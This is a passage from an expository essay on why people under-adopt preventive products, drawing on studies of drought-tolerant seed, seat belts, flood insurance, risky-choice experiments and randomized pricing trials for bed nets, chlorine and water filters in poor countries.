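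The missing effect of recent drought probably doesn't count for much against the idea that farmers learn from informative events. Nearly two-thirds of the fields in the survey had a severe or extreme drought at some point in 2012, so there were few drought-free farmers for comparison. Only about 2 percent of corn acres were drought-tolerant that year, so most farmers went through a drought without seeing how the seed performed in one. By contrast, hybrid corn was already growing in some fields when the 1936 drought hit, and *The 1936 Corn Belt Drought and Adoption of Hybrid Corn* suggests that the drought may have increased adoption by revealing a tolerance that farmers had not known about. The American survey is better evidence against the simpler view that a recent scare is enough to make people buy protection.

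It also suggests that farmers with good information can act on a risk without waiting for a demonstration. These farmers have access to advisers and company trials, and switching to a slightly different commercial seed is a small change for them. In the African trial, by contrast, switching from local to improved seed raised input costs from about $13 per hectare to between $63 and $100.

### What made the seed easier to adopt

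It helped that the protection reduced yields little or not at all in ordinary years. Swarna-Sub1 yields the same as Swarna when there is no flood, and African drought-tolerant maize did slightly better than comparable improved varieties in normal rain. American farmers may have been less sure of this, and McFadden and colleagues suspect that fear of lower yields put some of them off. Such fears are hard to dispel because yields also vary for other reasons. A farmer who plants drought-tolerant corn in a wet year and gets a poor crop because of pests may well blame the seed.

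The benefit of adding insurance is less clear. It covered severe losses that would otherwise have discredited the seed, and households offered it recovered much better from disasters. But in both seasons, fewer of these households bought the seed than in communities where it was offered without insurance, perhaps because of the higher price. Free insurance may work differently, since Boucher and colleagues cite an experiment in Kenya in which it increased the use of certified seed. Tolerant seed and insurance both help only in bad years, so farmers who buy them together still see no benefit after a good one.

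Combining drought tolerance with a trait that is useful in every season gets around this problem. Lybbert recommended pairing it with early maturity, which benefits farmers over a wider range of weather. He also recommended reliable labels and no extra charge for poor farmers. American seed companies combined traits on a large scale. By 2016, 91 percent of drought-tolerant cornfields also had herbicide tolerance, according to AgroPages. In McFadden and colleagues' survey, about a fifth of all fields had drought tolerance, herbicide tolerance and Bt together, nearly as many as had drought tolerance at all.

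This is stronger support for bundling than Rogers had. But a farmer may have chosen one of these seeds for its weed control, or because a dealer recommended it, and hardly thought about drought. The 22 percent is therefore a poor measure of how many farmers wanted drought protection enough to seek it out. Such farmers also have less reason to drop the seed after a run of wet years, especially if the dealer's best seed for weed control is also drought-tolerant. Farmers did pay about $10 more per bag of 80,000 seeds for the trait in 2016.

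## Seat belts, flood insurance and experiments on rare accidents

Most American drivers believed that seat belts worked, whereas farmers had some reason to doubt that drought-tolerant seed did. According to the Marist Poll, a 1985 study for the automakers found that 86 percent of Americans believed belts saved lives, but only 41 percent used them. The 41 percent figure was probably too high if it came from people's own reports. MMWR, the weekly bulletin of the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), put national use at 15 percent in early 1985 and 23 percent by the end of that year.

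Price and supply can't explain the gap either. Federal rules had required belts in the front seats of all new cars since 1968, according to the National Academies' *The Impact of Legislation, Enforcement, and Sanctions on Safety Belt Use* (2007). Most drivers were not using a device they believed in and had already paid for.

### One trip or forty thousand

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. The three psychologists estimated that about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. But the average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving. If *p* is the risk on one trip and trips are independent, the chance of at least one such accident in a lifetime is

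1 − (1 − *p*)^40,000

This comes to about 1 percent for a fatal accident and 33 percent for a disabling injury.

Adding up the trips makes the risk look larger, but it doesn't change whether a belt is worth wearing, because the effort adds up too. Suppose that buckling takes two seconds per trip, or about 22 hours over a lifetime. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), a research note from the US traffic safety agency, reports that lap-and-shoulder belts cut the risk of death in the front seat of a car by 45 percent. If a fatal accident shortens a life by 40 years, the belt saves its wearer about 75 days on average, or 80 times the time spent buckling. The ratio is the same for a single trip, where two seconds of buckling saves a little under three minutes on average. These figures leave out the discomfort of the belt and the injuries it prevents.

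Slovic and colleagues argued that the longer view could change minds because people can only worry about so many things. To get on with life, they ignore dangers such as falling elevators and exploding televisions, and they are likely to ignore a risk of one in 3.5 million too. Experience further discourages belt use, because every safe trip rewards the driver who left the belt off and mildly punishes the one who wore it.

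The researchers tested the longer view on 79 people, mostly students, who had answered an advertisement in a university newspaper. One group read the odds for a single trip and the other read the odds for 40,000 trips. In the first group, 10 percent thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39 percent of the second group expected to wear one more. A law requiring seat belts or airbags was supported by 54 percent of the first group and 78 percent of the second.

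Each group also read advice about belts. The single-trip group read that they were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that they were "quite important", so the study can't separate the effect of the odds from the effect of being told what to conclude. It also measured only what people expected to do, and Slovic and colleagues doubted that the new attitude would last through many more safe trips.

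There is better evidence that some drivers judge the risk trip by trip. Researchers who tracked 100 cars for a year found that occasional belt users buckled up on more than 80 percent of fast interstate trips but only about half of slower ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why People Buckle Up in Cars, But Not in Cabs*. These drivers had the same belts, and presumably the same opinion of them, on both kinds of trip.

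### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

Before seat belts came with every car, automakers had to sell them. Nash Motors put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000. Ford made a more serious attempt with its 1956 models. It fitted stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way slowly in a crash, offered belts and a padded dashboard as options, and set aside a third of its advertising budget of almost $22 million to promote safety. Within months Chevrolet was well ahead in sales, and Ford's managers ordered the advertising back to styling and horsepower. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to The Henry Ford museum's page *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*

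Ronan (1979) disputes this in *Seat Belts*, a history for the US Department of Transportation. Ronan bases much of the argument on a Ford press release that compared first-year orders for various options.

| Option | First year | Share of buyers ordering it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | 11–14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
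| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

The range for belts is there because Ronan gives two figures, Ford's "one of every seven" and a later 11.2 percent.

This is close to the comparison needed to test the theory of preventive innovations, since one company offered both kinds to much the same customers, and the preventive ones did well. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because padding cost $16, far less than an automatic transmission, and no other option had a national campaign of this kind behind it. But the figure for belts may understate demand. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, told Congress that the company had suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month, and could not keep its dealers stocked.

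The claim that the campaign hurt sales is weak. Ford's factory sales fell 25.5 percent in 1956, but the whole industry's fell 26.6 percent. Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6 to 28.4 percent, while General Motors stayed at 50.8 percent. It is harder to say whether the campaign helped, because Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had barely changed its own. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, published on the enthusiasts' website Mac's Motor City Garage, says the campaign did no visible damage but most buyers ignored it.

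Ronan also repeats a claim by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that General Motors executives pressed Ford to stop promoting safety because they feared that talk of crashes would put people off driving. If Nader was right, sellers were a bigger obstacle in 1956 than buyers. But Nader was a fierce critic of the industry, and Ford's managers could have panicked over Chevrolet's lead without pressure from General Motors.

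Both sides of this argument consider whether people would buy belts, but not whether they would wear them. Ronan blames the ten-year delay in adopting belts for 200,000 deaths. That figure assumes people would have worn them, but very few did when belts became standard. Only 11 percent of drivers wore one in 1980, according to CDC figures cited by the Marist Poll. A 1956 Ford buyer decided whether to buy belts once, in a showroom displaying pictures of crashed cars, while a driver decides whether to wear one about 800 times a year, guided only by a long run of uneventful trips.

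### Reading the odds and finding them out

Psychologists have a name for each of these situations. In a decision from description, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In a decision from experience, they have to learn them by trying. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared the two using 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel. One of their problems is much like a choice about whether to buy protection:

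- lose 3 points for certain, or
- take a 10 percent chance of losing 32 points, and otherwise lose nothing.

The gamble, a 10 percent chance of losing 32, is slightly worse on average than the sure loss, since 0.1 × 32 is 3.2. Half of the students read the problem roughly as stated here. The others could press two buttons as often as they liked to see the outcomes before making one choice that counted. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent took the sure loss, compared with 28 percent of those who learned by pressing the buttons.

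To underweight a rare event is to choose as if it were less likely than it is, and to overweight it is to choose as if it were more likely. Across the experiment's six problems, students who sampled tended to underweight rare events, while students who read the odds tended to overweight them.

Much of the underweighting seems to come from how little people sampled. Students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in all, or about seven times per button. The chance of pressing the risky button seven times without seeing the loss is 0.9^7, or 48 percent. Twelve of the 25 students who sampled this problem saw the loss less often than its true rate, and all twelve gambled. Six of the other thirteen did. These groups are small, but the same pattern appeared in the other problems that allowed a comparison.

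The second half of the outcomes a student saw also predicted 75 percent of final choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half. A rare loss is usually not among a person's most recent experiences, so even someone who has had one may give it little weight.

Driving is more like an earlier experiment by Greg Barron and Ido Erev (2003), in which people had no free practice. They chose repeatedly between two buttons and saw the result each time. When one button carried the same sure loss of 3 and the other the same one-in-ten chance of losing 32, they chose the gamble 60 percent of the time.

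Researchers still disagree about what causes these results. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, accept that some gap exists but consider its causes and exact nature unclear. Unlucky samples can't fully explain the gap, because other experimenters have found one even when people saw every possible outcome. The losses are also trivial, since a student who lost 32 points lost only 64 cents. The design's strength is that it holds the payoffs fixed and changes only how people learn about them, which no survey of drivers can do.

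Telling people the odds is not a sufficient remedy. In another experiment, Slovic and colleagues had people play a farm management game in which they could insure against five natural hazards. Each policy cost $500, just above the average loss from the hazard it covered. The hazards differed only in how often they struck and how much they cost.

| Chance of loss | Size of loss | Share who insured |
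|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

The fewest players bought insurance against the largest loss, which would have cost them the farm. Standard economic theory predicts that people should be keenest to insure against that loss, and so does the idea that people overweight small probabilities. Slovic and colleagues gave two reasons for the result. People don't like to worry about unlikely events, and they see insurance as an investment that ought to pay something back. Perhaps people overweight a rare event when it is one of two things on a page in front of them, but ignore it when they face a long list of decisions about a farm, a situation that seems closer to ordinary life.

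A risk of 0.2 percent is still far higher than the risk of a disabling injury on a single car trip. Even a driver who remembered all 800 of last year's trips would have a better than 99 percent chance of remembering no such injury.

### Safety devices that people buy and stop using

In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel. Taking the panel out of the car left little worth stealing, but within two weeks most of these buyers had stopped doing it. Yechiam, Erev and Barron reported this in a 2006 paper on how experience affects the use of safety devices. Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021) retell it in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* as an example of learning to be complacent.

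The car radio is a useful case because the same people decided whether to buy the protection and whether to keep using it. They paid for it when they had only heard about theft, and stopped using it after a couple of weeks without a break-in. This doesn't prove that experience of the risk changed their minds, because they were also learning how tiresome it is to carry part of a radio around, which is easy to overlook when buying. An experiment can hold that inconvenience constant, but car owners learn about it and the risk at the same time.

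Plonsky and colleagues held it constant in a four-player game they designed with the COVID-19 pandemic in mind. The "reckless" option paid 1 point 98 percent of the time and lost 60 points otherwise. If nobody in the group was reckless, the "responsible" option always paid zero, which is better on average. Players saw neutral names for the options and knew all the payoffs. They still chose the reckless option 91 percent of the time.

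The researchers then added a third option, representing a health app that usually saves its user time. If nobody was reckless, it gained the player 2 points 90 percent of the time and lost them 19 points the other 10 percent. Although this was riskier than being responsible and worse on average, players chose it 62 percent of the time, and use of the reckless option fell to 16 percent.

Plonsky and colleagues also tested the idea outside their abstract game, on a contact-tracing app at a nursing home. Use among the employees more than tripled once the app also saved them a little time each day, and it stayed high for at least four weeks. This kind of bundling fits the laboratory results, since the employees got the reward every day. The test was small, covering a single workplace over four weeks. Results from the game also suggest a risk in bundling, which is that people may choose whichever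 option usually feels better, even if another would protect them more.

### Flood insurance after a flood

If quiet periods wear down people's caution, a disaster should restore it for a while. Flood insurance is a good test because American households mostly renew it every year, and the policies leave a record of what people did. It was also hard to sell. Slovic and colleagues noted in 1978 that even a government subsidy covering 90 percent of the premium had done little to increase sales, so price was probably not the main obstacle.

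In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Justin Gallagher (2014) tracked the number of flood insurance policies in US communities before and after large regional floods. In the year after a flood, the number of policies in the communities it hit rose by about 9 percent. The increase then shrank steadily and was gone about nine years later.

A 9 percent rise is small, only nine more policies in a town where 100 households had insurance. Some households in the flooded towns may have bought policies because lenders or aid officials insisted, not because they had changed their minds. But Gallagher also found a rise about a third as large in unflooded communities that shared a television market with flooded ones, so news alone seems to have led some people to buy insurance.

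The fading looks like forgetting, but it needn't be. Imagine a homeowner who remembers every year on record and estimates the risk as the number of floods divided by the number of years. A flood pushes the estimate up, and each dry year afterwards brings it down a little. If the estimate before the flood was *p*, it takes

1/*p* − 1

dry years to return to where it started. Where floods come once a decade that is nine years, so a homeowner with a perfect memory would behave much as Gallagher's communities did. Where they come once a century it is 99 years, and a return to normal within nine would be far too quick.

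The timing of the decline therefore doesn't show why it happened unless we also know how often each place floods. Gallagher compared the data with several models of learning, and the best fit was one in which people forget past floods or have incomplete information about them. It is hard to tell from counts of policies by community whether homeowners forgot the flood or sold their houses to people who had never seen it, because either would have the same effect on coverage.

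A drought can show a farmer that drought-tolerant seed works, but few homeowners need a flood to convince them that insurance pays claims. A flood probably changes how likely another one seems, or how readily it comes to mind. Gallagher's results suggest that floods can lead people to buy insurance, but the effect wears off, and someone who cancels after eight years without a flood is as exposed to flood losses as before.

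### Laws, reminders and airbags

Slovic and colleagues conceded at the end of their paper that if people would not take a longer view, only enforced laws or devices such as airbags might protect the majority. Belt use in the United States has supported this fairly well. New York's law, the first in the country, took effect around the start of 1985 and raised belt use far more than any advertising campaign had. According to the CDC, use in the state rose from 16 percent before the law to 57 percent four months after it took effect.

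Other states followed. National use rose from under 15 percent in 1979 to over 80 percent in 2006, and the National Academies' report attributes most of the increase since 1983 to laws and highly visible enforcement. Many early laws were "secondary", so police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. States later upgraded to "primary" laws, which let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. Observers for NHTSA watched more than 143,000 front-seat occupants in June 2025 and estimated that 91.3 percent were wearing belts.

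Seat belt use is now only slightly higher in states with primary laws (91.9 percent) than in the rest (88.7 percent), and the margins of error overlap. The two groups of states also differ in other ways, such as how many people drive pickup trucks, whose occupants wear belts less often. The jump in New York is stronger evidence for having a law at all, because belt use was measured in the same state only a few months apart.

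The laboratory work suggests that a modest fine may have succeeded where the risk of death had failed because tickets are far more common than serious crashes. A driver may get a ticket, or know someone who has, and everyone who passes a police checkpoint sees it. American penalties for not wearing a belt have been fairly low, which also suggests that how often people expect a penalty matters more than its size. Heavier penalties may even backfire in some settings. Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, ran a game with one safe and two risky options. A moderate tax on the more attractive risky option made players safer, but a high one made them less safe.

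The law may also have worked for reasons that have little to do with fines, since some drivers needed only a prompt. *Seat Belt Reminders*, a page from the Swedish transport agency Trafikverket, describes a Swedish researcher's study of people who didn't wear belts. Most were in favor of wearing them, and usually said that the trip was short or that they had forgotten. Only 2.5 percent were truly opposed. The group behind the study concluded that more education would achieve little, and that people needed a reminder in the car whenever they forgot.

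The people who still don't wear seat belts tend to be those who most need them. In 2024 about 9 percent of adults in front seats were unbelted in the daytime, but unbelted adults made up about 40 percent of the adults killed in those seats. If belted and unbelted people had equally dangerous crashes, and belts cut deaths by 45 percent, that share would be about 15 percent. The difference presumably reflects who the unbelted are and how they drive. The National Academies' report lists drinking drivers, young men and people with previous crashes among those least likely to buckle up. This pattern is hard to reconcile with any theory in which people adopt protection in proportion to their own risk.

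Drivers don't have to remember to use an airbag every day, and they can't easily stop using it after a few years without an accident. Regulators in the late 1960s took up automatic protection partly because they had given up on persuading people to buckle up. But airbags have to be installed at the factory, so somebody must persuade or compel the manufacturer, as Congress had once done with railroads over brakes and couplers.

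The government proposed a rule on automatic protection for car occupants in 1970, but after years of dispute and delay NHTSA cancelled it in 1981. The Supreme Court ordered the agency to reconsider, and Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, issued a compromise in 1984. The National Academies' report suggests that the fight over automatic protection may have held back efforts to get people to use the seat belts they already had.

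## Bed nets, chlorine and deworming pills in poor households

American drivers who left their seat belts unbuckled had already paid for them, but families in poor countries often still have to pay for protection, and even a price of a few cents can deter them. Over the past few decades, economists have tested this by offering families the same health product at randomly chosen prices.

The trials also help to separate the rarity of the harm from other obstacles to prevention. In parts of western Kenya, a pregnant woman may get as many as 230 bites from malaria-carrying mosquitoes in forty weeks, or nearly six a week. Malaria is common there, so the tendency to underweight rare events probably doesn't explain why a family might not buy a bed net.

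### Nets at Kenyan prenatal clinics

The best-known of these trials, reported in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (Cohen and Dupas, 2010), took place in 2007 at 20 public prenatal clinics in western Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned five clinics to give away insecticide-treated nets, eleven to sell them for 10, 20 or 40 Kenyan shillings ($0.15, $0.30 or $0.60), and four to offer none. Even the highest price reflected a 90 percent subsidy.

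At clinics that gave nets away, 99 percent of women took one. About 92 percent bought one at $0.15, 82 percent at $0.30 and 39 percent at $0.60.

Many aid organizations at the time charged for nets on the grounds that a price keeps nets away from people who won't use them and makes buyers feel obliged to hang them. Cohen and Dupas designed the trial to test both ideas. On unannounced days, women who had agreed to a price and put down the money drew an envelope that might contain a further discount or a free net, so women who had agreed to the same price paid different amounts. If paying creates a sense of obligation, those who drew a free net should have used it less than those who paid.

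Interviewers later visited 226 women at home without warning. About 60 percent were using the net, and use did not clearly vary with either the price on the clinic's poster or the amount a woman had finally paid. Women who paid more were also no sicker, as measured by anemia, a common sign of malaria. Where nets were free, 70 percent of all the people who came to the clinics ended up with a net hanging at home, compared with about 15 percent where nets cost $0.60.

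The estimates of use are imprecise because so few women bought nets at the top price. Some of those who refused may also have had a net already, since a vaccination campaign the year before had given one to every mother who brought a young child. Cohen and Dupas had estimated that take-up would fall by about 75 percentage points if the price rose from zero to $0.75, the usual subsidized price in Kenya. *Pricing and Access* (Kremer and Holla, 2008) reports that the estimated fall was smaller but still large, at 55 points, among women in their first pregnancy, who would mostly have missed the campaign.

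### Pills, chlorine and water filters

Trials of other products found much the same thing.

| Product and place | Take-up at the lower price | Take-up at the higher price |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets at clinics, Kenya | 99% (free) | 39% ($0.60) |
| Deworming pills at schools, Kenya | 75% (free) | 19% (about $0.30 per child) |
| Chlorine for drinking water, Zambia | 76% ($0.09) | 43% ($0.25) |
| Ceramic water filters, Ghana | 89% ($1.40) | 21% ($4.20) |

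The deworming figures come from a program that treated schoolchildren for free for three years, then began charging at randomly chosen schools. The fee was per family, so the price per child depended on how many children a family had at school. Kremer and Holla report that this variation made no difference to take-up. Charging anything seemed to put parents off, whereas demand for nets at the clinics fell only a little at the lowest price. Parents of infected children were no more likely to pay than other parents.

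The chlorine figures come from a door-to-door sale to about 1,260 Zambian households, which used the same kind of surprise discount as the Kenyan clinics. Innovations for Poverty Action describes the sale in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* J-PAL, a network of economists who study poverty, reviews this trial and more than a dozen others in *The impact of price on take-up and use of preventive health products* (2018).

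Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2020), in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness-to-Pay*, offered a water filter to 1,265 rural households in Ghana. About half heard a fixed price. The rest named the most they would pay, then drew a price from a cup. If the drawn price was no higher than the bid, the household bought the filter at the drawn price. Otherwise it could not buy one. A household did best to bid the most it was truly willing to pay, because a lower bid could only lose it a filter it wanted and a higher bid could only commit it to a price it didn't want to pay.

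Nearly everyone would pay something, but the median bid was only 10 to 15 percent of the filter's cost of about $15. Berry and colleagues used the bids and the filter's effect in its first month to estimate that the median household would pay $1.12 to prevent one case of diarrhea in a young child. They calculated that this equals about $40 per year of healthy life, far less than policymakers usually assume health is worth.

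### Whether people used what they got

People given free nets mostly used them. *Subsidies for Health Products* (Dupas 2013) describes a later Kenyan trial in which the share of nets in use rose from 60 percent after three months to over 90 percent after a year. Free nets were as likely to be used as nets people had paid for.

This is almost the opposite of what happened with seat belts. Nets and seat belts both take some effort each day, since a family that sleeps in its living room may have to put up the net every evening and take it down every morning. But a net also prevents mosquito bites from the first night. This immediate benefit makes nets a slightly imperfect test of how prevention spreads, and may partly explain why free supply was enough.

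Products for treating water did less well. In Ghana, the filter reduced the share of young children with recent diarrhea from 21 percent to about 14 percent in the first month. A year later, only 40 to 50 percent of the filters were undamaged and in use. By then, children in households with a filter were having more diarrhea than children in households without one, and the harm was mostly in families that had bid less than the median. J-PAL's *Willingness and Ability to Pay for the Kosim Clean Water Filter* suggests that some families may have cut back on other precautions because they had a filter. The filter works well only with regular cleaning, so a family that stopped maintaining it could have been less protected than before.

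In Zambia, a higher asking price for chlorine also seems to have screened out some people who would not have used it. Among households that bought chlorine, a 10 percent higher asking price was associated with 4 percent more use, according to J-PAL. The amount they actually paid after a discount had no effect on use, which suggests that paying more did not make people feel more obliged to use it.

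### What a response to price can show

People buy less of most things when the price goes up, so a steep fall in demand doesn't by itself show a problem with prevention. To show that, a trial would have to offer the same families a performance-improving product at the same range of prices, which none of these trials did.

Children's shoes are fairly close to a performance-improving product. In *Keeping the Doctor Away*, Meredith, Robinson and colleagues (2012) gave 999 Kenyan households coupons for randomly varied discounts on rubber shoes, which help to prevent hookworm because the larvae enter through bare feet. About a quarter of parents said the main reason to buy shoes was to have their children properly dressed, a benefit parents can see at once. Yet price explained about 78 percent of the variation in purchases. In a Bangladeshi experiment cited in *Prices, peers, and perceptions (P3)*,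 only 5 percent of households bought a modern cookstove at full price, though these stoves can save fuel as well as reduce smoke. Neither product is purely performance-improving, but both results suggest that poor families can be very sensitive to price even when a benefit is easy to see.

Families will pay surprisingly little for these products compared with what they seem to be worth to them. Cohen and Dupas cite evidence that treated nets cut child deaths by at least a fifth in places where malaria is the main killer of young children. A net lasts three to five years. A mother who turns one down at 60 cents might lack the money that day, give too much weight to the present, doubt that the net works, or expect to benefit from her neighbors' nets. Each of these reasons would produce the same falling demand curve.

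### Too little cash, or too much weight on today

Cohen and Dupas suspected that the women lacked savings or credit. Another possibility is present bias, a tendency to give what happens today extra weight over anything later. It can stop people from making cheap purchases with large benefits, because buying tomorrow always looks slightly better than buying today.

Suppose someone multiplies all future costs and benefits by β, where a β of 1 means no bias. A net costs *p* and is worth *B* over its lifetime, and going without it for one day costs *b*. Buying today is worth −*p* + β*B*. Planning to buy tomorrow is worth β(−*p* + *B* − *b*), since the payment is now in the future too. Waiting looks better whenever

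*b* < *p*(1 − β)/β

With a price of $0.60 and a β of 0.7, the right-hand side is about 26 cents. If a family values four years under a net at $50, one night is worth about 3 cents, so the family waits. It faces the same choice the next day and may never buy the net, although it would gain more than $49 from it.

If the next chance to buy is instead a month away, the family buys at once, because by waiting it would lose about a dollar's worth of protection. Procrastination should therefore do more harm at a shop that is open every day than at a clinic a woman visits every few weeks.

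The Kenyan results don't fit that prediction. In the later trial, Dupas gave households with school-aged children vouchers that they could redeem at local shops within the next three months. At $0.60, 73 percent bought a net, compared with 39 percent of the women at the clinics. Demand fell to about 33 percent at $1.50 and 6 percent at $3.50. The two trials involved different kinds of households, so the comparison is loose. But the three months gave households time to save as well as time to put off buying, and saving seems to have mattered more.

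Giving people cash is a better test because a family that is short of money should use it to buy more preventive goods, while a family with strong present bias should be tempted to spend it on something enjoyable. Meredith and colleagues gave households small random sums, averaging 35 shillings against a weekly income of about 900. The money was too little to make anyone noticeably richer, but it still raised purchases of shoes.

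Vivian Hoffmann's experiment in Uganda, which Kremer and Holla describe, used larger sums. Some households got free nets that they could exchange for cash, and others got enough cash to buy nets for the whole family. In the first group, 99 percent kept at least one net. In the second, 85 percent bought at least one, though they could have kept all the money. They had just heard a statement about the dangers of malaria and may have felt that a net was the expected choice. Even so, it is hard to believe that most of them placed little value on nets. According to J-PAL's review, people with only two weeks' notice of a sale would pay an average of $2.34 of their own money for a net, and more than twice as much when researchers had given them the cash.

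Credit also seems to help, but its effect doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because delaying payment makes the purchase easier for a family with either problem. In India, 52 percent of households bought at least one full-price net when they could borrow the money. When the same researchers returned five years later and offered subsidized nets for cash, only 11 percent bought any, though other things may also have changed in that time.

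The evidence on savings devices is ambiguous in the same way. Meredith and colleagues cite a Kenyan study by Pascaline Dupas and Jonathan Robinson in which a box with a lock raised spending on preventive health by 68 percent. The lock may have protected the money from its owner's impulses, or from relatives and thieves. In the voucher trial, asking people to promise aloud that they would buy a net did not make demand less sensitive to price. This is weak evidence against present bias, since there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

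The evidence for a shortage of cash is stronger than the evidence for present bias. Present bias probably matters more for tasks people must repeat, such as cleaning a filter or adding chlorine to every container of water.

### Doubts about the benefit

Information didn't increase demand in several trials, which suggests that doubt isn't the main obstacle. Meredith and colleagues read some households a script about worms, how they spread and why shoes protect against them. Later questions showed that the parents had learned from it, but they bought no more shoes than parents who hadn't heard it. Smaller trials with soap and vitamins in Guatemala, India and Uganda also found no effect of information. In the voucher trial, Dupas tried marketing messages that stressed how much illness malaria causes or how much treatment costs, but neither made people more willing to pay the higher prices.

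Most of these products were already familiar. Kenya's health ministry and a large charity had advertised nets heavily for years, so people had little left to learn from another message. Hearing that a net works also doesn't give people the experience of sleeping under one.

Dupas (2014), in *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, tested how the price households face for a first bed net affects their willingness to pay for a second. In the first year she offered households a new kind of net at random prices between zero and $3.80. A year later she offered all of them another for $2.30. Households that had faced a low price the first time were more willing to pay for the second net, although many aid workers had feared that people who got the first one free would refuse to. Dupas attributes this to learning and found no sign that people had come to expect the lower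 price.

Families also learned from their neighbors' experience. Households that had to pay in the first year were more likely to buy a net if many of their neighbors had received free or very cheap ones. So some people had underestimated the nets despite the advertising, and a free one was enough to change their minds. The one-time subsidy for seed and fertilizer in Mozambique had a similar lasting effect, which suggests that people can learn about a preventive product much as they learn about a performance-improving one, if it does something they notice.

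Kremer and Holla report that parents with more social ties to families at schools that received deworming pills were about 3 percentage points less likely to have their children take the pills, and more likely to say that the pills did not work. A free trial helps only if the person trying the product can tell that it is working. The deworming program had reduced school absence by about a quarter, but a parent would struggle to see that in one child, who might miss school for many other reasons.

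### Benefits that go to other people

Nets also protect people who don't own them, by killing mosquitoes and leaving fewer infected people for the rest to bite. In a Kenyan trial that Cohen and Dupas cite, malaria, anemia and child deaths fell as much in households within 300 meters of villages with free nets as in the villages themselves. A family surrounded by nets therefore has less reason to buy its own. Dupas found some sign of this, since households with more subsidized neighbors in the first year were less likely to buy a net in the second.

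The benefit to neighbors is unlikely to explain many of the refusals at the clinics. Researchers estimate that about half of a population must use nets before the wider community gets strong protection, but in a 2007 survey of the area, only around 30 percent of households with school-aged children owned a long-lasting net. The benefit to neighbors is still a good reason for a government to pay for nets.

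Family members can also disagree about whom to protect. Mothers were about 9 percentage points more likely than fathers to redeem the shoe coupons, so the person with the money may not be the one who most wants the child protected. But offering the net vouchers to mothers did not increase redemption.

### Paying for a cure

Medicine offers the closest thing to a comparison with another kind of product. Dupas writes that demand for malaria treatment is much less sensitive to price than demand for prevention, especially among the poor. That fits the theory of preventive innovations, because a parent can see that a child has a fever, and the medicine helps within days.

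Price still matters for treatment. *Price subsidies increase the use of private sector ACTs*, a review of studies of the main malaria drugs, covers four experiments that compared subsidized with unsubsidized groups, and subsidies raised use in all four. Families may also raise money more easily in an emergency, by borrowing from relatives or selling something, whereas few people would lend a neighbor money for a bed net. So families may pay for a cure because the illness is visible, or because the illness lets them raise cash they otherwise couldn't.

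Deworming pills are a treatment, because they kill worms that a child already has, but demand for them collapsed just as it did for nets. A mild infection may cause nothing more obvious than tiredness. Demand seems to depend on whether people can see the harm, as with weeds in a field.

### Free supply

The simplest way to get nets to more households was to stop charging for them. The World Health Organization endorsed free distribution in 2007, the same year as the clinic trial, and Britain's government cited Cohen and Dupas in 2009 when it called for an end to health care fees in poor countries. J-PAL's *Free bednets to fight malaria*, a case study updated in May 2025, says the trials contributed to this shift. It reports that the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for free nets, had distributed more than 192 million by 2024. J-PAL also reports that free deworming programs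 in India and four other countries covered over 350 million children as of 2023.

Selling nets can also work, at least where mosquitoes are bad enough. *Cost-sharing strategies combining targeted public subsidies with private-sector delivery* describes a valley in southern Tanzania where agents had sold nets since 1996 for about a third less than the full cost of delivery, with an extra discount for pregnant women and young children. By 2001–2003 about 75 percent of people slept under a net, though few of the nets carried working insecticide. This was not a randomized trial, and the valley had unusually many mosquitoes. In earlier years an unprotected resident had received nearly 1,500 infectious bites a year, or about four a night, so people had good reason to want a net just to sleep better. Still, the program shows that charging for nets doesn't rule out high coverage if sellers have years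 to build a market.

Giving a product away wastes more when many people take it and then don't use it. In one Kenyan trial, households had to redeem a voucher at a shop to get free chlorine. J-PAL reports that the trip screened out 88 percent of those who would have accepted free delivered chlorine but not used it, without reducing the number who treated their water. Charities had hoped that charging a price would screen out non-users, but the voucher did so while still letting families with no spare cash get chlorine.

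Another approach is to put a chlorine dispenser beside the well or spring, so that people can add a dose as they fill their containers. According to J-PAL's review, dispensers are a good way to raise use without subsidizing people who won't use the product. Boiling water in Los Molinas took fuel and time at home, whereas using a dispenser takes a moment at a place where people already go. The dispenser is also a reminder to treat the water, and neighbors waiting in line can see who uses it.

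### Lentils for vaccinations

Vaccines in India were already free, but children need several visits to complete the course. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a trial in rural Rajasthan, published in 2010, that made the supply reliable by holding vaccination camps in some villages on a fixed day every month. In other villages the camps also gave parents a kilogram of lentils for each vaccination and a set of metal plates when a child finished the course.

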